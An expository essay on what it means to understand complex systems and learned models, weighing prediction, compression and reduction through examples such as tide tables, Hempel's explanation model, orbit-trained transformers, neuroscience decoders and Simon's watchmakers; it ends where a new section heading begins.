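# Prediction, Reduction and the Understanding of Complex Systems and Learned Models

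## The question and the terms it needs

Scientists and philosophers disagree about what it takes to understand a complex system such as an ocean, a brain or an economy. Some look for the ability to predict the system, some for a reduction of it to its parts, some for an explanation of why it behaves as it does, and some for a way of thinking about it that leads to new research. Artificial neural networks, the programs behind current AI systems, have made the disagreement practical, because engineers can read every number inside one and still have trouble predicting what it will do. The disagreement is much older than computers, and most of it already appears in the study of the tides.

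### The tides

A tide table lists the times and heights of high and low water at a harbour, often years ahead. The method behind modern tables dates from about 1867, and NOAA's *History of Tidal Analysis and Prediction*, a short account from the US government's ocean agency, credits the physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, with making it practical. The method, harmonic analysis, treats the height of the water *h* at time *t* as a sum of simple waves:

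*h*(*t*) = *h*₀ + *A*₁ cos(*ω*₁*t* − *φ*₁) + *A*₂ cos(*ω*₂*t* − *φ*₂) + …

Here *h*₀ is the average level. The rate *ω* of each wave depends only on how the moon and sun move, so it comes from astronomy. The size *A* and the delay *φ* differ from port to port, so they come from a tide gauge in the harbour. George Darwin (1899), in *The Tides and Kindred Phenomena in the Solar System*, wrote that high accuracy needs about twenty waves. The largest, due to the moon, has crests 12 hours 25 minutes apart, and the main solar wave has crests exactly 12 hours apart. Adding just these two cosines produces the spring and neap tides. Suppose the lunar wave rises 4 feet above the average level and the solar wave 2 feet. When their crests coincide, the water rises 6 feet, which is the spring tide. A week later the lunar wave has slipped about six hours behind, so its crest meets the solar trough and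 the water rises only 2 feet, which is the neap tide.

The forecasts are accurate. For Aden, where the tide ranges over as much as eight and a half feet, Darwin compared 116 predicted high waters from 1884 with the gauge. The error in height was two inches or less in 91 cases and never more than four. Forecasts for stormier ports are less accurate, because wind and air pressure also move the sea. None of this requires an account of how water moves. In *Oceanic Tides*, the oceanographer David Cartwright (1977) described Darwin's rules as practically a "cook-book recipe" for taking about a year's record at the place, extracting the sizes and delays, and extrapolating for many decades.

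Isaac Newton's theory of gravity, published in 1687, explains why there are tides at all, which the recipe does not. The moon pulls hardest on the side of the Earth nearest to it and least on the far side, so the water tends to heap up at both ends, and the Earth's rotation brings most harbours two high waters a day. The force that raises tides grows in proportion to the mass of the attracting body and shrinks with the cube of its distance. The sun is 25.5 million times as heavy as the moon but 389 times as far away, and the cube of 389 is about 59 million, so the sun's tidal force should be 25.5/59 of the moon's, or a little under half. If we round this to half and count the moon's tide as one unit, the two together should raise a tide of one and a half units when they pull in line and half a unit when they pull at right angles. The resulting ratio of about three to one between spring and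 neap tides is roughly what people observe.

The theory on its own, though, gave poor forecasts for particular harbours. Its simplest version assumes that the ocean always has the shape it would reach if the forces had unlimited time to act. High water at new and full moon should then come at noon and midnight everywhere. In the Pacific it comes closer to six o'clock. Six hours is the largest possible error, so Darwin judged the theory "nearly as much wrong as possible" about timing. Newton knew that the motion of the water could account for this. In a canal around the equator, a free wave keeps up with the sun only if the canal is about 13¾ miles deep. Real oceans are far shallower, so the wave would lag, and the steady result is low water where the simple theory predicts high water.

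That corrects the physics but does not give a table for any actual port, because coasts and sea beds are irregular. *Tidal science before and after Newton* (Woodworth, 2023) traces Liverpool's first reliable public tide tables, from the eighteenth century, to a general scheme that the mathematician Daniel Bernoulli had built on Newton's theory. The Holden family, who made the tables, had to correct the scheme for the port's tidal range, its delay and its mix of lunar and solar tide, using four years of observations by the local dockmaster.

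So four things that people tend to run together come apart in this case. Prediction is what the tables provide.

A reduction of the tide would explain it in terms of the ocean's parts and how they interact, that is, how each stretch of water pushes on the next over the real sea bed. Harmonic analysis divides the tidal curve, not the ocean, into pieces. Darwin presented these pieces as the tides of imaginary moons and suns. One stood still among the stars, some moved backwards, and some repelled the water instead of attracting it. It did not bother him that no such bodies could keep to their orbits. A decomposition can be very useful for prediction even if its pieces correspond to no physical parts of the system.

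Newton explained the tides, and his explanation also applies to cases that have never occurred. It shows that if the moon were at half its present distance, its tidal force would be eight times as great, which nobody could work out from the tidal constants for Aden.

Thomson reasoned that if the solid Earth yielded to the moon as freely as the sea does, the sea would not rise relative to the land. He needed both Newton's theory and the measured height of a small fortnightly tide to conclude that the Earth as a whole is stiffer than glass. Darwin later worked backward from the friction of the tides to a possible origin of the moon.

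### What understanding is, and what is evidence of it

Darwin thought the tide tables proved that people in 1899 understood the tides. "Prediction must inevitably fail, unless we have lighted on the true causes," he wrote. He reasoned that a wave fitted at a period with no physical cause would get different constants from each year's record, whereas the real constants stay fairly steady. This is a decent argument that the periods are right, but a weaker one that we know the causes. Thomson had already described a case that counts against the claim about causes in his 1882 lecture *Tides*. The sun attracts the sea, but it also heats the air, which drives winds and pressure changes on the same daily cycle. The analysis cannot separate the two effects, so the constant could be perfectly steady, and the forecast excellent, without anyone knowing how much of the solar tide each effect causes.

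Cartwright, with far better tables to hand, thought that scientists would never fundamentally understand the tides until they could map the waves across the open ocean. In 1977 they had no satisfactory map. They could not balance the energy either: the moon was doing work on the tides at an estimated 3.5 million million watts, and friction in shallow seas accounted for only about 1.7 million million. Half the energy was going somewhere unknown while ships came and went by the tables without trouble. (Satellites that measure the height of the sea have since transformed the maps, as Woodworth recounts.)

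Darwin and Cartwright differ over how to interpret the tables' success, even if they agree on every entry. A criterion of understanding can state what understanding is, or what to accept as evidence that someone has it. For example, a doctor can treat a fever as good evidence of infection without thinking that the fever is the infection.

*Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how much depends on this. The paper is about whether machines understand things, but the point also applies to people. Two programs predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP stores a finite list of past observations and gets 83% of a test right. EQUATION computes *d* = ½*gt*², where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, and gets only 76% because the formula ignores air resistance. An imaginary Dr Benchmark, who thinks understanding consists at least partly of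 test performance, can conclude that LOOK-UP understands falling objects better. Dr Decode treats performance only as indirect evidence and prefers EQUATION, because its internal workings capture how distance depends on time. The two agree on every score, so rerunning the test will not settle their disagreement. Many arguments about understanding are stuck in the same way, with one side offering a fact as evidence and the other rejecting it as a definition.

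Other arguments are stuck because nobody has said what is supposed to be understood. Chen and colleagues recommend naming both the system that does the understanding and its target. For complex systems, it helps to split the target into the behaviour and the level of detail.

People can change which behaviour of a system they are asking about. Cartwright attributed the continuing research on tides to a shift of interest from how tides change over time at one place to their pattern across the whole ocean.

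The level of detail matters because an explanation of why spring tides are larger than neap tides is worth having even if it cannot predict the time of high water at Aden to the nearest twenty minutes. Biologists study ecosystems, organisms, organs and cells. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that none of these levels is the single right one, and that the choice depends largely on the researchers' aims.

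We also need to specify who does the understanding. The Holdens kept their method secret for many years, so only their family could make those tables, but any pilot with a copy could use them while understanding almost nothing. A scientific community might also understand something that no single member does. Once people fill in these blanks, "we have understood the tides since Newton" and "nobody understood the tides in 1977" can both be true.

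### Learned models

A neural network is a long calculation. It takes an input expressed as numbers, multiplies them by other numbers called parameters (or weights), adds up the results, applies some other simple operations, and repeats this through many layers to produce an output. For a language model, the input is a stretch of text, and the output is a probability for each possible next fragment of text. The parameters stay fixed while the model is in use, while the intermediate results, called activations, change with every input.

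A learned model gets its parameters from training, not from a programmer. Training usually starts from random values. A computer runs the network on an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. People choose the layout of the network, the data and the measure of error, but not the resulting parameter values. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn."

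People mostly want to know how such a model generalises, meaning how it behaves on inputs that were not in its training data, especially inputs unlike any that were. A network might get its training examples right by storing the answers, as LOOK-UP does, or by learning a regularity behind them, as EQUATION does. Two such networks could agree on every example anyone has tried and disagree on the next. Good performance on familiar inputs is therefore a poor guide to performance on unfamiliar ones, which is one reason to look inside the network.

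Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a learned model's behaviour by its internal computations. An obvious place to start is the neuron, a single unit with a single activation. Barez and colleagues review early studies which found that the first layers of an image network detected edges and deeper layers responded to more complex patterns, and that text networks contained individual neurons that tracked quotation marks or the length of a line. But many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so researchers have turned to features, which are patterns of activity that stand for something and that may be spread across many neurons. One widely held hypothesis is that features are directions in the space of possible activations, nearly at right angles to each other, which would let a layer hold more features than it has neurons.

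Researchers use "feature" both for a pattern inside a model and for the thing in the input that the pattern stands for, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge, which causes some confusion. Williams and colleagues call the pattern the vehicle and what it stands for the content. It is clearest to use "feature" only for the pattern. A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out a task, such as adding two whole numbers.

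Researchers test their ideas about what a component does by intervening on it. The bluntest intervention is ablation, which means removing a part to see what changes. For example, researchers might set a component's activations to zero, run the same inputs again, and compare the outputs. If the model can no longer add but does everything else as before, the component matters for addition, but finding out how takes further experiments. Darwin could only do this in his imagination. He began his account of tidal prediction by "obliterating the sun", and remarked how easily one could find the constants for each of his imaginary moons if one could remove all the others.

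This makes it odd to say that learned models are not understood. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) describe the puzzle in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. Researchers with access to a model know its parameters and layout. They can compute its output for any input, measure everything inside it exactly, repeat any experiment perfectly, and change any part at any moment. It is as if a physicist knew all the particles and forces in the universe and could move each atom at will. Yet Ayonrinde and Jaburi write that understanding "remains elusive". The tides were nearly the opposite case, because harbours had reliable forecasts long before anyone could measure the tides in the open ocean.

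Here, a prediction is a correct statement of what a system will do, made before anyone observes it and without simply running the system. Computing an output by running the model therefore does not count as a prediction. It gives the correct answer for one input but no information about inputs nobody has tried, just as writing down the time of high water from the quay records only that day's tide.

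Part of the puzzle goes away once we specify the level of detail. Ayonrinde and Jaburi borrow three levels from the neuroscientist David Marr: what a computation is for, what algorithm and representations it uses, and how a physical device carries it out. We have almost nothing left to learn about a neural network at the level of the device, so our ignorance is all at the other two levels. We still have to say what a person would need to have, at those two levels, to understand the model.

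There are four main views of what it takes to understand a system, and each can serve either as an account of what understanding is or as a rule about what to accept as evidence of it. On the first view, a person understands a system when she can correctly predict what it will do. On the second, she must be able to explain its behavior by its parts and how they interact. On the third, she must be able to say why it behaves as it does, including how it would behave if things were different. On the fourth, her way of thinking about the system must make new research, experiments and abilities possible.

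## The case for prediction

Suppose two people both say they understand the tides at Aden. One way to test them is to ask each of them to predict next month's high tides, then compare the predictions with the actual tides. Anyone with a marked pole can do this, without knowing any physics or having a theory of what understanding is. Explanations are much easier to fake, because a forecaster has to commit herself before the event, while people who already know the outcome can make up a story for almost any result. A fluent account of why the tide was late last Tuesday may feel like understanding to both the teller and the listener.

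We can also score forecasts. If a forecaster gave probability *p* to what actually happened, her penalty is −log₂ *p*, measured in bits. Someone who gives rain a 99% chance is penalized about 0.01 bits if it rains and 6.6 bits if it stays dry. Overstating confidence raises the average penalty. If it rains on 70% of days like today, a forecaster who always says 70% averages 0.88 bits a day, and one who always says 99% averages 2. In the long run, stating the true probability gives the lowest average penalty. So a forecaster can score well only by knowing something about the weather or by copying someone who does, like the pilot who steers by the Holdens' tide tables.

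### Explanation and prediction as one argument

The classic reply to the objection that prediction leaves out the "why" is that explaining and predicting are the same reasoning done at different times. Hempel and Oppenheim's *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (1948) begins with a thermometer plunged into hot water. The mercury dips briefly and then climbs. The glass warms first and expands, which leaves the mercury more room. Then the heat reaches the mercury, which expands much more than glass does.

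Hempel and Oppenheim thought every explanation of this type had the same form. It starts from statements of the particular conditions, *C*₁ to *Cₖ* (a glass tube, mercury in it, hot water around it), and general laws, *L*₁ to *Lᵣ* (how glass and mercury expand, how slowly glass conducts heat). From these premises a person deduces *E*, a description of the event. They set four requirements. *E* must follow logically from the premises, the derivation must need the laws, the premises must be testable by observation or experiment, and the premises must be true. The derivation is an explanation if we find the premises after we know the event happened, and a prediction if we have the premises and derive *E* before the event.

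It follows that no explanation is fully adequate unless someone who had its premises in time could have predicted the event. For example, people say a car overturned because a tyre blew out at high speed. Nobody could have predicted the crash from that alone, so Hempel and Oppenheim called the explanation incomplete. They thought explanation mattered in science because of its "potential predictive force", which lets people anticipate events and partly control them. If they are right, it makes little sense to demand an explanation on top of a properly derived prediction. But a prediction counts as an explanation only if its premises include true general laws, so a good forecast based only on a list of tidal constants for Aden, which contains no such laws, is not an explanation.

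### Understanding as compression

Information theory offers another argument for the view. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin said that "comprehension is compression", and the philosopher Daniel Wilkenfeld developed a similar idea into an account of understanding, on which a person understands something to the extent that she has a compact representation of it and a way of using that representation to generate useful information. In *Why We Care About Understanding*, Queloz and Beckmann (2026) discuss both ideas and explain how compression depends on prediction.

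The penalty −log₂ *p* is also the length, in bits, that an efficient code would give to an event with probability *p*. Good forecasts therefore make for short records, because nobody needs to store what she can predict. To see whether a model *M* really shortens a body of data *D*, we add up two lengths:

*L*(*M*) + *L*(*D*|*M*)

*L*(*M*) is the length of the model, and *L*(*D*|*M*) is the length of what we still have to write down once we have the model, such as starting values and exceptions. The model compresses the data if the sum of these two lengths is less than *L*(*D*), the length of the data without any model.

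Take a place where a weather front usually brings one unbroken six-hour band of rain each day (Queloz and Beckmann use a similar example). A plain record marks every hour as wet or dry, which takes 24 bits a day, or 720 bits for thirty days. Suppose it takes 60 bits to write down the six-hour rule. The rain can start at any of 19 hours, so 5 bits are enough to give the start. One more bit each day shows whether the rule held, and on the days when it failed we write out all 24 hours. If it held on 27 days out of 30:

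*L*(*M*) = 60

*L*(*D*|*M*) = 27 × 6 + 3 × 25 = 237

The total is 297 bits instead of 720. The rule would waste space over a single day, since it takes 66 bits to replace 24. At the average rate of exceptions, it starts to save space on the fourth day.

We could also use the complete thirty-day record as our model. Then *L*(*D*|*M*) is zero, but *L*(*M*) is 720, so we save nothing and have no forecast for day 31. LOOK-UP's stored list of falling objects has the same defect, which its test score did not reflect. We still have to record EQUATION's errors, but its formula stays the same length however many falls it covers. So someone who cares only about prediction and compression can have good reason to prefer EQUATION, despite its lower score.

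But compression is too easy to achieve. Johannes Kepler reduced two decades of Tycho Brahe's planetary observations to three laws. Queloz and Beckmann imagine a stenographer who shortens the same catalogue by rewriting it in shorthand. Both have compressed Brahe's data, but only Kepler can work out from a few sightings where Venus will be next month, because he found regularities in the motion of the planets rather than in the notation. A program that makes .zip files works like the stenographer, since it relies on repeated strings, whatever the text is about.

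Queloz and Beckmann therefore deny that understanding and compression are the same thing. They define understanding a domain as having a "structure-sensitive mental model that facilitates the prediction and compression of data" in it. They use "mental model" to mean an internal representation that preserves the relations between things in the domain. Such a model makes prediction possible, which in turn makes compression possible, so compression is only the "representational shadow" of understanding. Understanding deepens as the model becomes more compact, accurate and widely applicable. Newton's laws give a deeper understanding than Kepler's partly because they also cover moons, comets and tides.

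Queloz and Beckmann call accurate forecasts of new data the most direct evidence of a good mental model. This supports prediction only as evidence of understanding, because understanding consists in having the model, and two students with identical exam results can differ in whether they have one. They think people need the concept of understanding because track records are usually short and drawn from routine conditions, while we want to know whom to trust when conditions change. So we ask the doctor to explain her diagnosis, or give the student an unusually hard problem.

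They also explain why people prefer short theories. People have to be able to remember a theory, show it to others and teach it. Training for accuracy alone does not favour such theories. Queloz and Beckmann expect it to produce "opaque understanding", which combines high predictive power with a complexity that nobody can communicate, and they think many neural networks and large climate models are already examples. In the two-part code, these systems have a small *L*(*D*|*M*) and an enormous *L*(*M*).

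The label "opaque understanding" is generous, so it is important to specify who is supposed to understand. Even if a network has opaque understanding of the weather, a meteorologist who reads off its forecasts may understand the weather no better than a pilot with a tide table understands the tides.

### Barometers, flagpoles and radiators

Hempel and Oppenheim's thesis is that every adequate explanation could have served as a prediction, and that every adequate prediction could serve as an explanation. From the late 1950s, philosophers produced counterexamples to both claims.

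A sharp fall in a barometer is a good sign of a storm, so a sailor can use it to predict one. But the falling barometer doesn't explain the storm, because a drop in air pressure causes both. Hempel could reply that barometers sometimes stick or break, so "a storm follows whenever the barometer falls" is not a true law.

The flagpole is harder to deal with. When the sun is 30 degrees above the horizon, a 10-metre pole casts a 17.3-metre shadow on level ground. We can deduce the length of the shadow from the height of the pole, the angle of the sun and the fact that light travels in straight lines, and this explains why the shadow is that long. We can use the same geometry to deduce the height of the pole from the length of the shadow, and this deduction also meets all four of Hempel and Oppenheim's requirements. Yet nobody thinks the pole is 10 metres high because its shadow is 17.3 metres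 long. So we can't tell from the logical form of a prediction what depends on what.

The philosopher Michael Scriven attacked the other half with cases in which an event can be explained but could not have been predicted. Paresis is a brain disease that develops only in people with untreated syphilis, so a doctor can explain a patient's paresis by his syphilis. But most people with untreated syphilis never get paresis, so the best forecast for any one of them is that he won't. Hempel (1962), in *Deductive-Nomological vs. Statistical Explanation*, distinguished deductive explanation from an inductive kind, which makes the event highly probable without guaranteeing it. The inductive kind doesn't cover paresis, which stays improbable even in people with untreated syphilis. Scriven made a similar point about evolutionary biology, where researchers can often explain an extinction that nobody could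 have forecast.

Hempel could answer that the doctor's explanation is incomplete, like the one about the burst tyre. Scriven thought this misdescribed how people explain things. In *The Second Decade (1958-67)*, Salmon recounts Scriven's example of a car radiator that burst because someone left the car outside without antifreeze on a night when the temperature fell to 10°F. If anyone doubts this explanation, we can cite the law that water expands when it freezes, but Scriven thought that citing the law justifies an explanation that was already complete.

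Scriven is right about how people talk, but paresis is a weak objection to prediction as a criterion of understanding. We can reasonably say that doctors only partly understand paresis until they can predict which patients will develop it. In the flagpole case, there is no such gap for further research to fill, and the prediction still doesn't explain anything.

Astronomers once had a rule that made a successful prediction, though nobody could say why it should hold. Johann Bode promoted the rule in the 1770s to describe the planets' distances from the sun. With the Earth's distance as the unit, it is 0.4 + 0.3 × 2*ⁿ*, where *n* is 0 for Venus, 1 for the Earth, 2 for Mars and so on. It gives 19.6 for the next planet beyond Saturn. In 1781 astronomers found Uranus at 19.2, a success that caused great excitement, according to *Why aren't there more AlphaFolds?* The rule failed 65 years later,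 when they found Neptune at 30.1 instead of the predicted 38.8.

### A network trained on orbits

Kepler could predict where the planets would go, and Newton later found the law of force behind their orbits. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a neural network that had learned to predict planets' positions, as Kepler did, would also learn Newton's law.

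They simulated solar systems with one to ten planets each and recorded the positions at regular intervals. The training data contained 10 million sequences, or 20 billion tokens (the units into which they divided the data). They used a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, with 109 million parameters, and trained it to predict the next position. It did this very well even for solar systems outside its training data, with an *R*² (a measure of fit on which 1 is perfect) above 0.9999. One step ahead, its average squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming that the planet had not moved. A hundred steps ahead, it was still about 1,000 times smaller.

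Newton's law makes the force between a planet and its sun proportional to *m*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are their masses and *r* is the distance between them. To test whether the network had learned anything like this law, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned it, training it a little further on a new task. They gave it the orbits of the eight planets in our solar system, with the true force at 1% of the points, and it predicted the force at the remaining points poorly.

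They then fine-tuned it to predict the strength of the force in a larger set of about 10,000 simulated systems. To find the law its predictions implied, they used symbolic regression, an automated search for a formula that fits a set of numbers. Five samples produced five different formulas. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which does not depend on distance. As a control, they gave the true masses, positions and velocities to a very simple method that predicts each force from the two most similar known cases. The same search then recovered Newton's law in all five samples, so the failure was not due to the search.

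A more general test gave the same result. The researchers made 100 small datasets in which each answer was a simple function of the masses, relative positions and velocities, and fine-tuned a separate copy of the network on each. Someone who thinks in Newton's terms should treat two orbits alike when these quantities are alike. The network often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for very similar ones. (Vafa and colleagues also tried three language models from 2025 on a small version of the force task, mostly with poor results. But they did not tell the models that the numbers were forces, and these models are now old.)

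These tests show what the network does after further training on a new task, not what it computes when it forecasts an orbit. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) looked inside the network and found a fairly mundane problem with how it represented position. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate symbol, so at the start of training two neighbouring positions were as unrelated as two random words. Even after training, the best linear readout of position from the network's representations had an *R*² of only 0.86. Without a decent map of space, a network can hardly compute distances or the forces that depend on them.

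Liu and colleagues then trained transformers on ordinary continuous coordinates, adding some noise to make the networks more robust. What the networks learned depended on how many past positions they received. When a network received 100, the researchers could read the dimensions of the orbit's ellipse from its activations almost perfectly (*R*² of about 0.998), and the force less well (about 0.9). When it received only two, they could read the force better (about 0.999) than the ellipse's dimensions (about 0.9).

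A little mechanics makes the second result less mysterious. Over a short time step Δ*t*, the next position is approximately

2 × (current position) − (previous position) + (acceleration) × (Δ*t*)²

A network given only the last two positions has to work out the acceleration, because its inputs already supply everything else in the formula. The sun's mass never changed in these simulations, so the network could do this without learning how force depends on mass, and it learned less than Newton's full law.

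The networks that saw more of the past made better forecasts, which is awkward for the prediction view. Fitting an ellipse to many points is less sensitive to noise than calculating a force from two. If we chose between the networks by their error on familiar orbits, we would choose the Keplerian one over the Newtonian one. Liu and colleagues conclude that prediction is necessary for a real model of the world but not sufficient. They expect the Newtonian network to do better in conditions unlike its training data, but they haven't tested this.

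### Predicting the effects of a change

A defender of prediction can reasonably reply that asking for the force on a planet is also asking for a prediction, and Vafa's network got that prediction wrong. Perhaps the mistake was to test people and networks only on cases like those they had already seen. Someone who understands a system should also be able to predict what will happen under new conditions and after interventions.

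This handles the counterexamples well. If we jam the barometer's needle, the storm still comes, and a sailor who knows only the correlation has no reason to expect that. Sawing two metres off the flagpole shortens its shadow, but lighting up the far end of the shadow with a lamp doesn't change the pole. Doctors can't say which patients with untreated syphilis will get paresis, but they can predict that a patient whose syphilis they cure early won't. Space travel depends on forces, and *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?*, an opinion piece in The Transmitter about the orbit experiment and its lessons for brain research, points out that nobody could send a rocket to the moon with a model that only predicts moving points of light.

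The amended view is clearly better than the original as a rule about evidence. Experimenters can jam the barometer's needle, and anyone can check whether the storm came. But some of the predictions it includes can't be checked. Nobody can halve the moon's distance to test Newton's answer about the tides. We believe that answer because we trust his theory, which has earned our trust through other predictions.

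The amended view is a different account of what understanding is. Jamming the needle is an intervention on the barometer only because it leaves the air pressure unchanged. To know that, we must already know something about what depends on what, which no list of past readings and storms contains. Many philosophers also regard the ability to answer such what-if questions as the mark of an explanation. So Hempel's symmetry returns, but only because the defender has widened "prediction" to include what the flagpole example showed was missing.

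The widened view still doesn't require explanation. If only predictions matter, nothing is missing from an oracle, a sealed box that correctly answers every question about what would happen after any change but never gives a reason. The philosophers Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks denied that such a box would count as a scientific theory, because scientists want to understand how the predictions come about. Neuroscientists now face a milder version of this problem.

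### Accuracy and understanding in neuroscience

Chirimuuta (2018), in *Prediction versus Understanding in Computationally Enhanced Neuroscience*, argues that making models of the brain more accurate has reduced the understanding they give. She uses de Regt's test of intelligibility. Roughly, scientists find a theory intelligible if they can see what sort of thing will follow from it without doing the exact calculation.

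One of her examples is the decoder, a program that turns recordings from the motor cortex into movements of a cursor or a robotic arm. A decoder from 1986, the population vector algorithm, assumes that each neuron has a preferred direction. The neuron fires fastest when the person or animal intends to move in that direction, and its rate falls off as the cosine of the angle between the intended and preferred directions. The program adds up the preferred directions, weighting each by how strongly its neuron responds, and the sum points in the intended direction. A neuroscientist can see at once what will happen if the neurons that prefer "left" become more active. The algorithm also assumes that the preferred directions are spread evenly, which researchers now think is false. This causes errors when they decode old recordings, but in live use the brain compensates for the bias, so the decoder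 works surprisingly well.

Later decoders were more accurate but harder to understand. By 2012 researchers were using a recurrent neural network, which feeds its own activity back into itself, and nobody can see at a glance what its equations imply. *Don't Fear the Bogeyman*, by Crook and Kästner, quotes at length a 2021 article in which Chirimuuta concluded that models of neural systems are "either very intelligible, or predictively accurate, but not both". She thought that even if someone wrote out all the equations of such a network, they would contain too many nonlinear terms for a scientist to understand them intuitively.

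Crook and Kästner accept that accurate models are often hard to understand. But neuroscientists want to understand the brain, and a model that is easy to understand may teach them very little about it. In their example, five factors determine some behaviour. Bob's model adds up two predictors, which he can do perfectly in his head, and his forecasts are bad. Alice's model has five predictors with different weights. She mixes up the weights and always forgets the fifth predictor, but her forecasts are still fairly good. Crook and Kästner conclude that Alice understands the behaviour better, although Bob understands his model better than she understands hers.

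The distinction is right, but the example does little to refute Chirimuuta. It measures how well Alice understands the behaviour by how well she predicts it, and the dispute is about whether that is a fair measure. Alice's model is also a weighted sum of five numbers, which makes it very different from a large neural network. She can see that raising the first predictor will raise the result, so her model easily passes de Regt's test. Crook and Kästner themselves say that whether scientists gain more understanding from complex models is an empirical question.

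Their example from working memory is more persuasive. Neuroscientists had suggested that brief changes in the strength of connections between neurons help the brain hold information for a short time. Researchers trained recurrent networks, some with this mechanism and some without, to remember items over a delay. Both kinds coped with distractions, but the networks with the mechanism lost their abilities more gradually when the researchers removed connections. Their activity also looked more like that of the primate prefrontal cortex.

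This gave neuroscientists some support for a hypothesis about the brain, even though nobody could follow the networks' equations. They can state the hypothesis in a sentence and see roughly what it implies, so it is intelligible by the standard Chirimuuta uses. The support came from comparing networks with and without the mechanism and from damaging their connections. Accuracy on the memory task would not have been enough, because both kinds of network could do the task.

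## The case for reduction to parts

Someone with an oracle that correctly predicted everything a brain would do might never find out that brains contain neurons. A reductionist would say she doesn't understand brains. On this view, understanding a system requires knowing what its parts are, what each part does, and how the parts together produce the system's behaviour.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reductionism in Biology* (2008) groups the claims called "reductionism" into those about what things are, what we can know about them and how we should study them. The first is that a whole is nothing over and above its parts. For example, two oceans that matched molecule for molecule, on the same sea bed and under the same moon, would have the same tides. Few people on either side of the debate deny this. But a person can believe it while knowing nothing about tides, so it gives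 us no criterion for understanding.

The claim about knowledge is that we can derive the laws of the whole from the laws of its parts, and that we understand the whole once we have done so. The claim about method is that scientists should study a complex system by taking it apart, which suggests that they understand it when they can say what each part does.

### Deriving the laws of the whole

The philosopher Ernest Nagel gave the standard account of such derivations in 1961. A gas is the usual example. Experiments show that the pressure *P*, volume *V* and absolute temperature *T* of a thin gas obey the law

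*PV* = *NkT*

where *N* is the number of molecules and *k* is a constant. If we apply Newton's mechanics to molecules bouncing off the walls of a container, we get

*PV* = ⅔*NE*

where *E* is the average energy of a molecule's motion. Mechanics has no term for temperature, so nobody can derive a law about temperature from mechanics alone. Nagel's solution was to add a bridge law, which connects a term in one theory to a term in the other. Here the bridge law is *E* = (3/2)*kT*, and putting it into the second equation gives the first.

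*Marrying the merits of Nagelian reduction and functional reduction* explains that, in the textbook version of Nagel's account, every term of the higher-level theory must match a term of the lower-level theory that applies to exactly the same things. The higher-level laws must then follow logically from the lower-level theory and these matches. Nagel himself accepted looser connections between terms.

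We can also learn from a derivation like this when to distrust the law. This one assumes that the molecules take up no room and don't attract each other, so anyone who has followed it will expect the law to fail, as it does, when a gas is very dense. Someone who had only fitted *PV* = *NkT* to measurements would have no reason to expect this, just as astronomers who trusted Bode's rule had no reason to expect it to fail for Neptune.

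Most reductions are less tidy. Lugg points out in *Putnam on reductionism* that Kepler's laws don't follow from Newton's laws alone. We also have to assume that the sun is much heavier than the planets and that the bodies are far apart, and even then we only get an approximation of Kepler's laws. Lugg suggests that a reduction might still succeed if the lower-level theory corrects the higher-level one and explains why it works as well as it does.

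### Rooms, watches and safes

Even when all the laws are known, the derivation may be too hard to carry out. In *The Architecture of Complexity*, the economist Herbert Simon (1962) defined a complex system roughly as one with many parts that interact in a way that isn't simple. He thought a person could be a reductionist in principle and a holist in practice, because inferring the whole from the parts is so difficult (the physicist Philip Anderson made a related point in *More Is Different*). But Simon was mainly interested in why studying systems by taking them apart works as often as it does.

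He imagined a building with perfectly insulated outside walls. Thick walls separate the rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. The temperature *T*ᵢ of each cubicle changes at the rate

d*T*ᵢ/d*t* = Σⱼ *r*ᵢⱼ(*T*ⱼ − *T*ᵢ)

where *r*ᵢⱼ is large for neighbouring cubicles in the same room, small for neighbours on opposite sides of a thick wall, and zero for cubicles that don't touch. If *r* is 1 per hour between two cubicles on their own, the difference between their temperatures halves every 21 minutes. If it is 0.01 per hour, halving the difference takes 35 hours. So each room settles to a single temperature long before the building does.

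Simon called such systems nearly decomposable, because interactions are strong within the parts and weak between them. Each part behaves almost independently over short periods, and over long periods it responds only to the aggregate behavior of the others, such as a room's average temperature. An engineer can therefore study one room at a time, then the whole building with one thermometer per room. If the building has 20 rooms of ten cubicles each, the second step needs 20 readings instead of 200.

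Simon told a story about two watchmakers to explain why nature should contain many systems like this. Hora and Tempus both make watches with about 1,000 parts. When the phone rings, Tempus has to put down his unfinished watch, and it falls to pieces. Hora makes stable units of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger unit, and joins ten larger units into a watch. This takes 111 small assemblies, and an interruption destroys only the one he is working on.

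Suppose there is a 1% chance of an interruption each time a watchmaker adds a part. Tempus will then get through all 1,000 parts only about 44 times in a million attempts, while Hora will complete a unit of ten about 90% of the time. Simon calculated that Tempus would take about 4,000 times as long per watch. Saltzer (1996), in *Suggestions for classroom discussion*, a set of notes for a course at MIT, corrected the arithmetic. To assemble *k* parts, a watchmaker must assemble *k* − 1 and then add another, and he needs 1/0.99 attempts on average before this works. The expected number of steps is therefore

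*S*ₖ = (1 + *S*ₖ₋₁)/0.99

starting from *S*₀ = 0. This gives 2,316,257 steps for Tempus and 1,174 for Hora, who is therefore 1,973 times as fast. Simon was wrong by a factor of two, which hardly affects his argument.

If complex things usually form bit by bit, most of those that survive will have stable subunits, as organisms have cells and armies have regiments. Scientists can then expect to find parts they can study separately, which makes research much easier. Simon illustrated the advantage with a safe that has ten dials, each with 100 settings. A burglar who has to get all ten right at once will need about 50 billion billion attempts on average. If each dial clicks when it reaches the right setting, he will need about 500.

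The argument is weaker for things that didn't form from stable pieces, such as a neural network whose training adjusts every parameter at once. Simon also recognised that the complex systems we know may be nearly decomposable because we fail to notice or understand any that aren't, since following all their interactions would take more memory and calculation than we have.

### Mechanisms and mere sums

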